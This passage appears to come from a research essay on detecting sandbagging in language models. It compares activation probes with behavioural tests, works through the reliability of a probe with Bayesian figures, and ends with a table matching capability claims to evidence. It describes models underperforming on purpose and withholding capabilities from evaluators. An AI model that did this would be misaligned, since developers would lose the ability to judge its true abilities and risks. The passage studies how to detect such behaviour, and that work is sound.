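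Niyigaba and colleagues also report promising but limited results. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between the changes in connectivity and a tendency to sandbag. Their method compares runs in which the model underperforms with runs in which it does better, and testers who are unsure whether a model is sandbagging may not have both kinds of run.

One objection to the third view is that behavioural methods are immature too. In the auditing game, the team made most of its early mistakes because it relied on transcripts and prompting, and Taylor and colleagues judged probes significantly more effective than these methods. It would be odd to ignore the better of two weak sources of evidence. The third view still fits the current evidence best, as long as it doesn't stop developers from collecting evidence about internals and responding to warnings from it.

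### When an internal signal is reliable enough to act on

How reliable a signal has to be depends on what the developer will do in response. Suppose that 5% of models at some stage of development sandbag, and that a probe raises an alarm for 90% of those and for 20% of models that don't sandbag. An alarm increases the probability of sandbagging from 5% to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%. The model probably still isn't sandbagging, but that chance is a good reason to spend another week on elicitation, and if the alarm is false the developer loses little more than the week.

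When the probe raises no alarm, the probability that the model is sandbagging falls to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.76), or about 0.7%. This figure depends on the 90% detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models known to be sandbagging, usually ones they made themselves. If the probe detects only 30% of models that sandbag for other reasons, the probability after no alarm is about 4.4%, hardly lower than before the test. A developer should therefore require much stronger evidence that a probe works before using the absence of an alarm to place a model below a threshold than before using an alarm to order more tests.

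The developer also needs to know what the signal represents. A direction in the activations might predict when a model is planning a cyberattack, and suppressing it might make the model stop. If the same direction is also active when the model debugs a large program or solves a security exercise, those results would still be correct, but the direction would represent something broader, perhaps long technical planning in general. A monitor based on it would then interrupt a lot of harmless work and might miss an attack that needed little planning.

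Before relying on such a signal, researchers should apply the earlier controls for probes and interventions, test the signal on harmless tasks that closely resemble the dangerous one, and repeat the tests after any further training of the model. Such checks can prevent mistakes even when a probe is poor. In the auditing game, the investigating team told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's scores rose. One probe's scores did not rise on the second sandbagging model, so the team rightly disregarded that probe.

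### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer may also have to decide whether a model could acquire a dangerous capability with modest further training. A model can fail at a task under every reasonable prompt and still learn it from a few training examples. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then train the model. The natural test is to train the model further with at least the data, computing power and skill an attacker would have. Internal evidence might one day show how close a model is to a new capability, but none of these experiments tested that.

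| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main way that evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task now | Reliable success at the task itself under realistic conditions, with no need for evidence about internals | The test is only a proxy, which the model passes from memory or by a shortcut |
| It can do the task in new conditions | Success in many different conditions, ideally with interventions showing that the same mechanism works in all of them | The new conditions differ in a way nobody tested, or the model handles them by another mechanism |
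| It cannot do the task | Failure under several kinds of elicitation that have recovered similar hidden capabilities, together with a known reason for the inability, such as a missing input or gaps in training | The elicitation is too weak, or the model withholds the capability in a way that the methods do not overcome |
| It will not acquire the capability with modest further training | Failure after training with at least an attacker's data, computing power and skill | Someone else has better examples or a better training method |
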